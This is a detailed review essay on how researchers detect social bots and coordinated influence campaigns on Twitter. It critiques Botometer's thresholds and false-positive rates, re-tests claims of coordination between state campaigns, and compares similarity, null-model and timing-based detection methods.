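Botometer scored an account by converting its 200 latest tweets, and other people's tweets mentioning it, into more than 1,000 numbers. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) groups these into six classes: the user's profile, friends, network, timing, language and sentiment. The profile numbers include the length of the screen name and the age of the account, and the language numbers include counts of verbs and nouns. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, then processed the numbers. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests and votes "bot" or "human". The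 tests are learned from accounts that people have already labelled. If 70 trees in 100 vote "bot", the raw score is 0.7.

That does not mean that the account has a 70% chance of being a bot, though Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023), in *Social Bots*, report that users very commonly read it that way. The developers changed the displayed scale to run from 0 to 5 and, in version 3, added a "complete automation probability" (CAP), which they calculated with Bayes' theorem:

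P(bot | score) = P(bot) × P(score | bot) / P(score)

The result depends heavily on P(bot), the base rate. If a score is three times as common among bots as among humans, an account with that score has a 75% chance of being a bot at a base rate of 50%, but only 35% at a base rate of 15%. The developers assumed 15%, the top of the range a 2017 study had estimated. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) says that the 2017 study used an earlier version of Botometer and did not check the results by hand.

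Botometer version 4 used separate random forests for different types of bot, such as spammers and fake followers. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on its own labelled data.

### From scores to headlines

Researchers converted Botometer scores into percentages by choosing a threshold, most often 0.5, and counting every account above it as a bot. Studies using this method attributed 19% of tweets about the 2016 US election to bots and estimated that bots made up 9.9% of the followers of German political parties. The best-known figure came from Pew Research Center's *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018), which estimated that automated accounts posted two-thirds of tweeted links to popular websites. Pew called the accounts "suspected" bots, but the broadcaster 12News reported that bots generated two-thirds of tweets linking to digital content. Pew also counted links rather than accounts, so a few prolific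 accounts could have posted many of them.

Pew was more careful than most. It used a threshold of 0.43 because a value near that gave the highest accuracy on 206 accounts that a third party had coded by hand, according to the chart page *The most accurate Botometer threshold for classifying bot accounts is below 0.5* (2018). Many studies adopted a threshold without checking any accounts.

The choice of threshold can reverse a finding. Botometer's developers Yang, Ferrara and Menczer collected tweets about two cryptocurrencies and about Apple stock. With a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets, but with 0.7 they posted a larger share of the Apple tweets. The cryptocurrency scores clustered around 0.6, while more of the Apple scores were close to 1.

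### Three months of daily scores

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer version 3 on accounts, most of which were clearly human or clearly bots. They used five datasets: 516 German members of parliament, 502 members of the US Congress, 928 bots that mostly identified themselves as bots, 27 German-language bots, and 2,161 accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled (1,462 as humans and 699 as bots). They scored all 4,134 accounts every day from 3 March to 2 June 2019.

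The AUC over all the accounts was 0.85. It was 0.93 for separating the US politicians from the self-declared bots, but 0.77 for separating the German politicians from the same bots. Since the bots were the same, the difference must come from the politicians. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used a score that ignores language-specific features, so German grammar was not the cause. They found that most of the misclassified politicians had hardly tweeted during the period.

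They then resampled the accounts to create populations of 100,000 with 15% bots and applied two thresholds from published studies. They reported how many of the flagged accounts were human and how many bots the tool missed. The false-positive rate in the last column follows from those two figures.

| Threshold | Accounts | Flagged accounts that were human | Bots missed | Humans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
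| Score of 0.76 | All datasets | 41% | 80% | 2.5% |
| Score of 0.76 | German politicians and bots | 76% | 90% | 5.6% |
| CAP of 0.25 | All datasets | 45% | 71% | 4.2% |
| CAP of 0.25 | German politicians and bots | 70% | 82% | 7.4% |

In the first row, Botometer found 3,000 of the 15,000 bots and also flagged about 2,085 of the 85,000 humans. People easily confuse the third column with the last, and even *Botometer 101* uses "false positive rate" for the share of flagged accounts that are human.

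These error rates also undermine the percentages that studies reported. The share of accounts that a detector flags is:

(share of bots × recall) + (share of humans × false-positive rate)

At the German error rates for a threshold of 0.76, Botometer would report 5.6% bots in a population with none and 6.3% in a population with 15%. The study of German party followers used this threshold and reported a rise from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. Nobody had measured the error rates for those followers, but if they were the same, the true share of bots would have had to rise by more than 60 percentage points. It is much more likely that the parties had gained followers with unusual accounts that the software classified as bots.

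The scores were also unstable. Over the three months, 27.2% of the self-declared bots scored both above and below the 0.76 threshold, as did 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American ones. A study that scored each account once could have obtained a different list of bots the following week.

### Looking at the accounts

Testing Botometer on politicians and self-declared bots cannot show how well it classifies accounts in an ordinary debate, so Gallwitz and Kreil inspected accounts it had flagged in the settings that published studies had examined.

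They first repeated the study of German party followers, because the original researchers had not shared their list and could not supply a credible example of a bot. In May 2019, Botometer flagged 51.8% of the followers as bots at the same threshold of 0.76, compared with 9.9% in the original study. They sorted the 270,572 flagged accounts by score and took every 2,500th. They then checked these 109 accounts by hand for odd timing, posting software and interactions with other users, and judged that none was a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, including a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account.

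For a second study, about vaccine-critical tweets, Gallwitz and Kreil did get the original list, which contained 197,971 supposed bots out of some 5.1 million accounts. They sampled every 1,500th account on the list, 132 in all, but 11 no longer existed. They found that 116 of the remaining 121 were run by people and showed no sign of automation. These people included a paediatrician in California and a senior economist at the RAND Corporation. The other five accounts used some automation for harmless purposes, such as advertising research jobs. Neither study's sample contained a social bot, which Gallwitz and Kreil defined as an automated account that poses as a person to manipulate opinion.

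Two other research teams checked Botometer's results by hand and also found that it had mislabeled accounts as bots. In a study of the debate about masks, Botometer flagged 29 of 500 accounts, but the researchers found no bots among the 500. In a study of attitudes to vaccines, the researchers found that only one of 68 flagged accounts was automated.

Gallwitz and Kreil went too far in concluding that the best guess for the number of social bots following the German parties was zero. They found no bots among the 109 flagged accounts they inspected, but at 95% confidence, as many as 2.7% of all the flagged accounts, or about 7,300, could still be bots. They also did not inspect the accounts that Botometer had rated human, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's results suggest that most bots would be among those.

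They also called the method circular, since choosing a threshold amounts to assuming how many bots there are. This is true if the threshold is not checked. But researchers can label a random sample of accounts from the debate they are studying, measure recall and the false-positive rate on that sample, and solve the equation above for the share of bots. The estimate will be poor when the two rates are close together, as they were for the German accounts.

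### Why the test scores were so high

A tool with an AUC of 0.99 can fail this badly if the test was much easier than the task, and Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) showed in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* that it was. They trained very small decision trees on the labelled datasets that researchers commonly use to build and compare bot detectors. On one of the most popular datasets, a single yes-or-no question classified 98% of the accounts correctly.

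In one dataset, asking whether an account had used the word "earthquake" worked as a test for bots. The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, whose software had replied to people tweeting about earthquakes and asked them for details. In another dataset, asking whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, five percentage points below the best published detector. The people who built that dataset had started from well-known users and automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

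Detectors that learn such quirks should fail on other data, and they did when Hays and colleagues trained random forests on nine of ten datasets and tested them on the tenth, leaving out a different one each time. In six of the ten tests, balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly, was between 0.52 and 0.57. Guessing would score 0.5. The forests did well on only three datasets, which shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

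The labels may also be wrong. In most of the datasets, people decided by eye which accounts were bots, and Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to suspect accounts whose opinions they dislike.

Adding training data can make a detector appear to improve more than it has. In April 2018 Botometer flagged 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter at the usual threshold, and in May 2019 only 0.4%. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had added the politicians to the training data as examples of humans. If so, that may also explain why Rauchfleisch and Kaiser got such good results for Congress. In May 2019 Botometer still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. The developers later added Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's bots to the training data for version 4, according to *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*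 (2020). This was sensible, but it meant those accounts could no longer serve as an independent test.

### The bot researchers' reply

Botometer's developers had never recommended much of what researchers did with it. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer advise users to label some accounts from their own data, choose a threshold that works on those accounts or try several, and preferably compare the full distributions of scores in two groups. They also ask people not to use scores to call their opponents bots. They accuse some critics of picking small groups of accounts on which error rates are high to dismiss the entire field.

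In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) object that Gallwitz and Kreil used a different definition of a bot from Botometer's. Many detectors count partly automated accounts as bots, so even a harmless account that automatically copies posts from another service may qualify. The objection is fair, but most of the flags in both samples would still be wrong under the broader definition. Counting all five automated accounts in the vaccine sample as bots would make 4% of the flags correct, or 12% if the 11 vanished accounts were bots too. In the German sample, eight accounts had posted through other apps, such as games, and counting them all as bots would make about 7% of the flags correct.

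Cresci and colleagues also argue that public figures are a poor test of the tool because their staff often run their accounts. This objection weakens the result for Congress, but the two samples are stronger evidence, and the people in them were mostly not public figures.

They argue, against Hays and colleagues, that biased datasets are unavoidable because one operator's bots tend to resemble each other and nobody can draw a random sample of accounts whose operators are hiding them. That may make a complete dataset of bots impossible, but it does not excuse the earthquake problem, which came from how researchers had collected the human accounts. They also call it unfair to compare tiny decision trees with general detectors, but Hays and colleagues had said explicitly that their trees were meant only to expose problems in the data, not to be useful detectors.

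In their reply, Cresci and colleagues successfully rebut the broadest claims. Gallwitz and Kreil declared the field "fundamentally flawed" after examining one tool, and Hays and colleagues tested only detectors that learn from labelled accounts, not those that look for groups behaving alike. Cresci and colleagues also cite several cases in which platforms removed malicious accounts that researchers had identified as bots, or independently removed accounts that matched the researchers' findings. These cases show that malicious bots exist and that researchers have found some of them.

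But the central objection still holds, and Cresci and colleagues largely accept it, agreeing that detectors generalise poorly and that users should always check some results by hand. A bot percentage based on an unchecked threshold is therefore not evidence of how many bots a debate contained. Comparing distributions, the alternative the developers prefer, can also mislead, because Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that all-human groups can have different distributions.

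### After Twitter closed its data

Botometer stopped scoring live accounts after Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023. Its successor, Botometer X, returns archived scores that the team calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to *Botometer X Python API*, the documentation from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media. These scores come from a simplified model that uses only profile information, so an archived score quoted in 2026 describes the account's profile as it was before June 2023. Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* notes that users can also submit their own data for new scores, but they must first get the data.

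The archive also largely predates accounts run by language models. Cresci and colleagues, drawing on work from 2023 and 2024, report that such accounts evade existing detectors. Their fluent and varied text removes many of the linguistic clues that Botometer used. Posting times and contacts may still reveal these accounts, but a detector trained on older bots would have to learn the new patterns from reliably labelled examples, which are now harder to collect. Some research has moved to other platforms. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026), for example, classifies the bots on Reddit and traces how they have changed.

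Many researchers have also turned from studying single accounts to studying groups. Yang, Varol and colleagues point out that coordinated accounts often look normal when inspected one at a time, and that not all of them are automated. A language model can make each account more convincing, but the accounts must still promote the same message. The observatory now offers a software library for detecting coordinated campaigns, listed in OSoMe's *Open Source*. Analysts using group methods don't have to determine whether a person or a program wrote a post, but Rauchfleisch and Kaiser warned that arbitrary thresholds can make these methods misleading too.

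## The claim that thirteen states worked together on Twitter

Researchers have also used group methods to ask whether governments help each other's campaigns. *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined campaigns that Twitter had tied to different governments and reported "intentional, strategic interaction amongst thirteen different states". It studied two supposed partnerships in detail, one between Cuba and Venezuela and one between Russia and Iran. Two years later, a second team compared many of the same campaigns with ordinary accounts and found no statistical evidence of cooperation.

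### Contact across borders

Wang and colleagues started with 84,262 accounts and about 120 million tweets that Twitter had published. They counted an interaction whenever an account in one state's campaign reposted, quoted, replied to or mentioned an account in another's. Their counts by country add up to 36,139 interactions, compared with about 12 million between accounts in the same state's campaigns, so about three in every 1,000 interactions were between different states' campaigns. Saudi accounts made 8,650 of these. Uganda was counted among the thirteen states because three of its accounts made five such interactions.

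In ten of the 13 states, cross-border activity rose and fell at different times from domestic activity, which the team took as a sign of a separate operation. In seven of the 11 states with enough data, cross-border interactions drew more likes on average than domestic ones, and the difference was statistically significant in five. Neither result is much evidence that the states worked together. Contact between countries would peak during international news anyway, such as the disputed Honduran election of 2017, and likes measure how readers reacted.

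The conclusion rested mainly on Wang and colleagues' openly stated assumption that every interaction between two states' campaigns was coordinated. Under this rule, a single repost was enough to count two governments as partners, and no pattern in the data could have shown that they weren't.

In the Russian and Iranian case, for example, the network contained 54 Russian and 329 Iranian accounts, and about 97% of the activity consisted of reposts of Russian accounts, mostly the IRA's. One of the central Russian accounts appears from its profile to be @TEN_GOP, the IRA's fake Tennessee Republican account. An Iranian employee pretending to be an American might have reposted @TEN_GOP without knowing who ran it, just as real Americans did. The paper's percentages also imply that the whole partnership consisted of only about 500 interactions over several years.

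The evidence for Cuba and Venezuela is better. Wang and colleagues found 6,469 interactions between 56 Cuban and 62 Venezuelan accounts. Some of these accounts belonged to named teams, such as TeamGoal, which had their own emojis, hashtags, and leaders who identified themselves in their profiles. Venezuelan accounts reposted the Cuban leaders and promoted the teams' members. Somebody had to set up the teams, so this is evidence of arrangement, but not of arrangement by the two governments. People commonly form clubs to gain followers by promoting each other, and supporters of two allied governments who share a language could easily join the same one.

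Wang and colleagues made a similar point about Iran, conceding that it might be only "passively engaged" in reposts of HispanTV, a Spanish-language outlet that the Iranian state controls. Accounts linked to Cuba, Venezuela and Honduras often reposted the outlet, and these reposts made up around 99% of their contact with Iranian accounts. The team also suggested that future work compare the campaigns with ordinary organisations seeking attention.

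### Turning shared hashtags into links

*Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) added a comparison with ordinary users. It also used similarity networks to measure similarity between accounts, since two accounts can push the same message without ever contacting each other. Researchers typically build these networks using a method set out in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020).

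The analyst picks one behavioural trace, such as hashtags, and counts how often each account used each one. A hashtag that half the accounts used is weak evidence of a connection, while one that only four accounts used is much stronger. The analyst therefore multiplies each count by a weight that is larger for rare items, a method called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use this version:

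weight of an item = ln(1 + number of accounts / number of accounts that used the item)

Each account is now a list of weighted counts, and the analyst compares two lists by taking the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity of A and B = (sum over all items of A's value × B's value) / (length of A × length of B)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The similarity is 1 when two accounts used the same items in the same proportions, even if one posted ten times as much, and 0 when they had no items in common.

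Suppose that 1,000 accounts took part in a debate and three of them used these hashtags:

| Hashtag | Accounts that used it | Weight | Uses by A | Uses by B | Uses by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #news | 500 | 1.10 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| #savethedam | 4 | 5.53 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| #football | 100 | 2.40 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With raw counts, A looks more like C (0.94) than B (0.65), because A and C both used #news four times. With the weights, A looks more like B (0.84) than C (0.55), because only four accounts in the debate used #savethedam, and A and B were two of them. A and B may be working together, or they may both live near the dam.

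The last step is to discard the weak links, because most active accounts have something in common and a network that includes every link is nearly useless. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, found that when accounts were linked for any shared behaviour, at least 60% of all possible pairs were connected in every campaign they examined. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* describes a stricter analysis of posts about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, which ignored accounts with fewer than ten reposts and kept only the strongest 0.5% of links. This left two visible groups, one spreading messages in favour of the White Helmets and the other against them.

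Strong links between accounts can still lead to people who are organising openly. In *Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections*, Axelrod and Paolillo (2025) studied 73,097 accounts that had reposted at least 20 tweets in election week. Even a very strict conventional significance threshold would have marked almost all of them as coordinated. They instead chose a threshold at a natural gap in the data, which left about 2,300 candidates. More than half of these, 1,212 accounts, were promoting Korean pop music, mainly the band BTS, during voting for two music awards. Another group was campaigning for Taylor Swift and urging people to "Vote Red", after one of her albums. Word-matching software could have mistaken that slogan for support for Republicans.

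### Ordinary accounts for comparison

A comparison group has to resemble the campaign's accounts in everything except taking part in the campaign. Earlier researchers had used members of Congress, academics, random accounts or people who followed at least five American politicians. None of these would help much in judging a Cuban campaign, since language alone would separate them from it. Seckin and colleagues matched their controls to each campaign by hashtag and date, which makes them a closer comparison. The team also replaced each account name with a consistent code, so researchers can still see when one account reposts or mentions another.

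The control accounts only partly match the campaigns, so much of what the campaigns did has no ordinary counterpart in the data. In the median campaign, the controls had used 31% of the campaign's hashtags, covered 44% of the days on which it posted, and mentioned, replied to or reposted 17% of the accounts that the campaign did. For one Iranian campaign, the controls had used only 3% of the hashtags.

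The campaign data also have a problem, because they contain each account's full history, including posts unrelated to the campaign. If an operator took over a real person's account, the data include that person's old conversations with foreigners.

### What 197 tests found

Pantè and colleagues used these datasets to compare campaigns from different countries on seven traces. Five were similarities in behavior: reposting the same tweets, linking to the same websites, using the same hashtags, reposting the same source within ten seconds, and using the same words. The other two were direct contact through reposts and through replies.

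For direct contact, they needed a score that did not simply reward busy accounts. They gave each account this one:

suspiciousness = (reposts of the other campaign / all the account's reposts) × (reposts of the other campaign / posts the other campaign wrote)

They calculated the same score for replies. An account that made 20 reposts, five of them from a foreign campaign that wrote 100 posts, scores 0.0125. If the account had made 2,000 reposts and the campaign had written 10,000 posts, the same five reposts would give a score 10,000 times lower.

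For each pair of states and each trace, the team then used the Mann-Whitney test to compare the campaign accounts' scores with the controls'. This test ranks all the scores together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. It produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups were really alike. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

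None of the 197 tests was significant. Before the comparison with controls, the direct contact between Qatar's campaign and one run from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had looked among the strongest. The p-values for that pair were 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies, so differences at least that large would occur by chance almost half the time. Hostility could also explain the contact, because the campaign from Egypt and the Emirates was attacking Qatar and a count of replies does not distinguish allies from enemies.

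Wang and colleagues had described partnerships between Cuba and Venezuela and between Russia and Iran. Neither pair is among the nine comparisons that Pantè and colleagues list in which campaign accounts scored higher than controls. The lowest p-value on the list is 0.39, for Armenian and Russian accounts that reposted the same tweets.

### How much the re-test rules out

The re-test covered only seven of the original thirteen states. Pantè and colleagues had no controls for campaigns from Serbia, Turkey, Indonesia, Honduras, Saudi Arabia or Uganda, which together accounted for 43% of the cross-border interactions in the original study. The re-test's best-known result concerns Qatar, which was not one of the thirteen, so even that result does not directly contradict any of the original findings.

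The Mann-Whitney test could also have missed some cooperation in the states it did cover. It uses only ranks, so an enormous score counts for little more than one just above the rest. If ten Iranian accounts had worked closely with Russia while thousands of others did not, the test could easily have missed the ten. Some campaigns were also tiny (Bangladesh's had 11 accounts and Qatar's had 29).

The result is also suspiciously consistent. If campaign and control accounts were equally likely to have links across borders, campaign accounts should have scored higher in roughly half of the 197 tests, and about ten p-values should have fallen below 0.05 by chance. They scored higher in only nine tests, and no p-value came near 0.05. The tests overlap because the same accounts appear in many of them, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

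A more likely explanation is that the controls were unusually similar across countries. Seckin and colleagues acknowledge that choosing people by popular hashtags favours very active users, and popular hashtags are also the ones that users in different countries are most likely to share. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), who tested timing on the same datasets in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, also suspect that this way of sampling the controls may distort comparisons. If the controls were too similar, the comparison would have missed modest cooperation between states.

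The paper's conclusion, that there is no statistical evidence of coordination between states, is consistent with these limits. *Investigating State-Backed Information Operations* (Lee, 2025), the University of Southern California's announcement, overstates this result. It quotes Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, as saying that the analysis demonstrates that "no country or state is coordinating with other states". A p-value of 0.49 cannot demonstrate that, because it is compatible both with no cooperation and with cooperation that was too small, too well hidden or too different from these seven traces to be detected.

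Still, the re-test seriously weakens the original claim. Wang and colleagues offered contact between campaigns as evidence of strategy, but where the two studies overlap, such contact was no more suspicious than contact between ordinary users. The burden of proof is on whoever says that governments cooperated. Luceri's other remark, that people from different states can talk to each other without coordinating, was sounder.

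These results concern links between states, but links inside a single campaign can be much stronger. *Five Myths About Influence Operations* (Ferrara, 2026), a preprint by another member of the re-test team, reports that accounts in state campaigns coordinated 7 to 70 times more tightly than matched ordinary users.

### A shared supplier

Two campaigns can also leave similar traces because they bought the same service. Until X removed the information, each tweet showed which app had sent it. Pote and colleagues used this information to examine 43 campaigns that Twitter had taken down. They found 48 apps named "erased" followed by a number, which appeared in 12 campaigns with very different subjects. One of them, erased40502, sent posts for campaigns attributed to ten countries, including Turkey, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Serbia.

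Pote and colleagues think the apps were probably part of a service that different customers rented. They could not confirm this, because the apps no longer exist. The shared name is weak evidence, since "erased" could be a placeholder for the names of deleted apps. The use of a single numbered app by so many campaigns is stronger evidence, and a commercial supplier is a more plausible explanation for it than an alliance of ten governments, some of them rivals.

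In other cases the shared tool was an ordinary product. Russian and Venezuelan campaigns both used Twibble.io, a service that automatically tweets new articles from a website, but each used it to spread its own material. A network that linked accounts by app would still have connected the two campaigns. Twitter made the same kind of error when it mistook Venezuelan trolls for the IRA because of a shared phone provider.

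Campaigns may also look alike because running them involves similar work. In *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found that a score trained to recognise one state's campaign sometimes ranked another state's campaign higher.

### Two Cuban pairs with the same similarity

Researchers can use control accounts to estimate how much similarity to expect, or they can calculate it with a null model. Even after TF-IDF has reduced the weight of popular items, two very active accounts can look alike by chance. If each has used hashtags 500 times, both will have used most of the popular ones, in roughly the same proportions as everybody else.

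Silva and colleagues adjust for this by randomly reassigning the items. Imagine a table with one row for each use of a hashtag, with the account in the first column and the hashtag in the second. Shuffling the second column leaves every account as active and every hashtag as popular as before, but makes it random who used which. The similarity between two accounts in the shuffled table is therefore the result of activity, popularity and luck. To save computing time, the team drew hashtags at random from the pooled list instead of reshuffling everything, and made 100,000 draws for each combination of activity levels. The p-value for a pair is then:

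p = (1 + number of random similarities at least as high as the real one) / (1 + 100,000)

Silva and colleagues picked out two pairs of hashtag users in the Cuban dataset, each pair with a similarity of about 0.74. Any fixed similarity threshold would have treated the pairs the same way. But fewer than one in 100 random draws gave a similarity that high for the less active pair (p < 0.01), while more than nine in ten did for the more active pair (p > 0.9). Two accounts with ten hashtag uses each would typically have a similarity of about 0.2 by chance, and two with 500 uses each would have a similarity above 0.9.

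The paper goes too far in concluding that the first pair is likely coordinated and the second is not. For the first pair, the null model rules out activity and popularity as explanations. It does not account for topics or communities, as Silva and colleagues acknowledge later, so two quiet accounts that both tweet about the same Cuban football club would also look surprising. For the second pair, the high p-value means only that their hashtags provide no evidence of coordination. Two busy accounts run from the same office could produce the same result.

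### How well the null model finds campaigns

To rank individual accounts, Silva and colleagues calculated p-values separately for reposts, hashtags and links. They combined the three for each pair, and then combined the results for all the accounts with which a given account shared anything. They tried eight ways of doing this on nine of the labelled campaigns. Multiplying the p-values at both stages worked best, with a mean AUC of about 0.75, but the results varied enormously:

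| Campaign | Campaign accounts scored | Control accounts scored | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 475 of 578 | 104 of 6,327 | 1.00 |
| Cuba | 428 of 503 | 1,505 of 30,099 | 0.97 |
| Ecuador | 227 of 786 | 358 of 21,137 | 0.93 |
| UAE | 2,822 of 3,658 | 450 of 10,545 | 0.88 |
| Iran 3 | 173 of 210 | 113 of 2,240 | 0.76 |
| China 1 | 124 of 699 | 1,106 of 42,120 | 0.67 |
| Iran 4 | 227 of 2,519 | 283 of 7,612 | 0.63 |
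| Iran 1 | 313 of 660 | 416 of 5,015 | 0.60 |
| Iran 6 | 148 of 209 | 700 of 16,885 | 0.34 |

The AUC of 0.34 for the last Iranian campaign is worse than random guessing, meaning that the control accounts usually looked more coordinated than the campaign accounts. An investigator without the labels could not have known that the ranking was reversed.

The table also shows that the method could score few accounts. To be scored, an account had to have made at least ten posts of the relevant type and used at least ten different items that were reasonably common in the data. About half of the campaign accounts met these requirements, but only 3.5% of the controls did. Even a perfect ranking would therefore have missed about half of the campaign accounts. The requirements also raised the share of campaign accounts from 6% to 50%, so precision measured on the remaining accounts would greatly overstate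 precision on a whole platform.

The filters may also help explain the poor result for Iran 6. The dataset contains only short stretches of each control account's history, so the control accounts that passed them were probably unusually busy. Busy accounts include fan clubs and spammers who really do coordinate.

Multiplying p-values also brings back some of the problem the null model was meant to solve. An account with 17 partners, each with an unremarkable p-value of 0.5, gets a combined value of 0.0000076. This is lower, and so more suspicious, than the 0.00001 given to an account whose only partner has the lowest p-value a single trace can produce. Active accounts tend to have more partners, so they can rise in the ranking without a single surprising link. Silva and colleagues warn that the combined values are not true p-values. They did not compare their method with an ordinary similarity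 network, so the AUC of 0.75 does not show that the null model improved detection.

Iannucci and colleagues tried four null models in their tests of timing and found that the choice strongly affected which campaigns seemed detectable. Pote and colleagues used another shuffling method on all 26 labelled campaigns and got a median AUC of only 0.56. Adding the app that sent each post raised it to 0.64, but outsiders can no longer use this information on new campaigns because X has stopped providing it.

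## Synchronised posting in 26 known operations

If two accounts share the same article within three seconds of each other, and do the same with the next 20 articles, one person is probably running both. Many detection methods therefore compare when accounts act as well as what they share. Researchers have tested these methods on the 26 labelled operations that Seckin and colleagues collected. The results depend heavily on the campaign, the type of activity compared and what counts as acting at the same time.

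### How close counts as together

A timing method typically links two accounts when they do the same thing within a fixed window, such as reposting the same post within a minute. If the window is too long, the method links strangers who saw the same news, and if it is too short, it misses campaigns whose staff act further apart. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore et al., 2025) tested 20 detection methods on all 26 operations, mostly with settings from earlier papers. Fixed windows in these methods ranged from ten seconds to seven days.

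The choice of time window matters even within a single minute. One method flags accounts that repeatedly repost each other's posts soon after they appear. On the Cuban campaign, with a ten-second window, 87% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it found only 12% of the campaign's accounts. With a 60-second window it found 59% of them, but its precision fell to 75%. On the first of the two Venezuelan campaigns, it found none of the accounts with either window.

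Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, tested seven window lengths, from ten seconds to a day, on 14 of the operations. They linked accounts that had reposted the same post and looked for tightly connected groups. In the campaign from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates and the one from Ghana and Nigeria, groups consisting mostly of campaign accounts appeared in more than 80% of the windows, even short ones. In the Armenian campaign and the first Venezuelan one, short windows almost never contained such a group. Longer windows made slower campaigns detectable but also included more ordinary users, so precision generally fell.

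Those precision figures are somewhat inflated because Panayiotou and colleagues calculated them only for windows in which a group made up mostly of campaign accounts had appeared. An investigator who didn't already know which accounts belonged to the campaign could not identify those windows. They also found that overlapping windows, which keep two nearly simultaneous posts from landing on opposite sides of a boundary, made little difference. But their method already merged each window with the next one before looking for groups, which may have solved most of that problem.

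Can the data supply the right window? Broniatowski (2021), in *Towards Statistical Foundations for Detecting Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on Facebook*, measured the time between successive shares of the same link by Facebook pages and groups. Across several searches, the shorter gaps clustered around two averages, about 14 and 40 seconds. Broniatowski modelled each cluster with a Poisson distribution, and a gap is equally likely under both when it lasts:

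(39.94 − 14.15) / ln(39.94 / 14.15) ≈ 25 seconds

Broniatowski counted anything up to 25 seconds as nearly simultaneous. The model is questionable, because people who share a link independently at a steady rate produce gaps that follow an exponential distribution, not a Poisson one. The results were also less sinister than the paper's title suggests. The most connected pages included several for pimple-popping videos, as well as The Brick Times, The Manchester Times and The Toms River Times, which look like local papers with one publisher. The 25-second window probably did detect prearranged posting, such as a newspaper chain putting one story on all its pages, but it could not show that anyone was deceiving readers.

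Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues avoided a sharp cut-off by giving each shared action a weight that decays as the gap grows. For every item that two accounts both used, their method takes each action by one account and finds the other account's next action on the same item. The strength of the link is then:

sum over all shared items and gaps of e^(−β × gap) / (number of accounts that used the item − 1)

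The division reduces the weight of popular items, and β sets the speed of the decay. Suppose β is 0.1 per minute and 11 accounts used a hashtag. Two uses a minute apart add 0.09 to the link, about 365 times as much as the 0.00025 added by two uses an hour apart. A five-minute window, by contrast, gives one-second and four-minute gaps the same weight and excludes a six-minute gap.

The method still requires a choice of β. For each trace, the team tried values from 0 to 10 and kept the one that maximised modularity, a measure of how much more densely accounts connect within groups than would be expected in a random network. Giving each trace its own time scale is an improvement, since people repost quickly and reply slowly. But modularity can be high even in random networks, so a high value does not show that the chosen time scale matches the campaign's actual timing.

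### Twenty methods, one answer key

The 2025 comparison ranked the 20 methods on each operation and averaged each method's ranks, so a method that always came first would score 1. The table gives some of these averages. Actions count as synchronised if they are of the same kind and occur within a five-minute window.

| Method | Timing | Average rank on weighted precision | Average rank on six measures |
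|---|---|---|---|
| Four traces with decay weights | Decay | 3.12 | 5.10 |
| Synchronised mentions | 5 minutes | 3.38 | 4.74 |
| Synchronised hashtags | 5 minutes | 5.58 | 5.18 |
| Reposts with decay weights | Decay | 5.85 | 5.67 |
| Synchronised links | 5 minutes | 9.96 | 10.74 |
| Fast reposts | 60 seconds | 11.08 | 10.56 |
| Fast reposts | 10 seconds | 13.65 | 12.87 |
| Shared reposts | 7 days | 15.35 | 15.04 |

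The team's own method came first on weighted precision, a measure the team had devised, and second on the average of all six measures, behind synchronised mentions. Weighted precision is the share of campaign accounts in a group, averaged over every campaign account that was grouped with others. A method therefore loses little by missing campaign accounts. Under this formula, a method that correctly paired two accounts from a campaign of 100 and grouped no others would get a perfect score.

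The winning method often found pure but small groups. On the first Venezuelan campaign, its best group contained only campaign accounts, but just 7% of them. BLOC, an older method that turns each account's actions and pauses into a string of symbols and compares the strings, found 76% of the campaign's accounts with a precision of 0.71. An analyst who wants a reliable first lead might prefer the smaller group, but measuring the campaign's size would require BLOC's larger one.

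The methods that detect synchronised mentions, hashtags and links each rely on a single trace. They use the same technique and time window, but their average ranks on weighted precision range from 3.38 to 9.96. A method that compares links finds little in a campaign that works through hashtags. The shared-repost method failed on the Iranian campaigns, and all four fixed-window repost methods found no accounts in the first Venezuelan campaign. Investigators don't know in advance which trace a new campaign will use, so finding nothing on one trace is weak evidence that there is no coordination.

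### Campaigns the software had not seen

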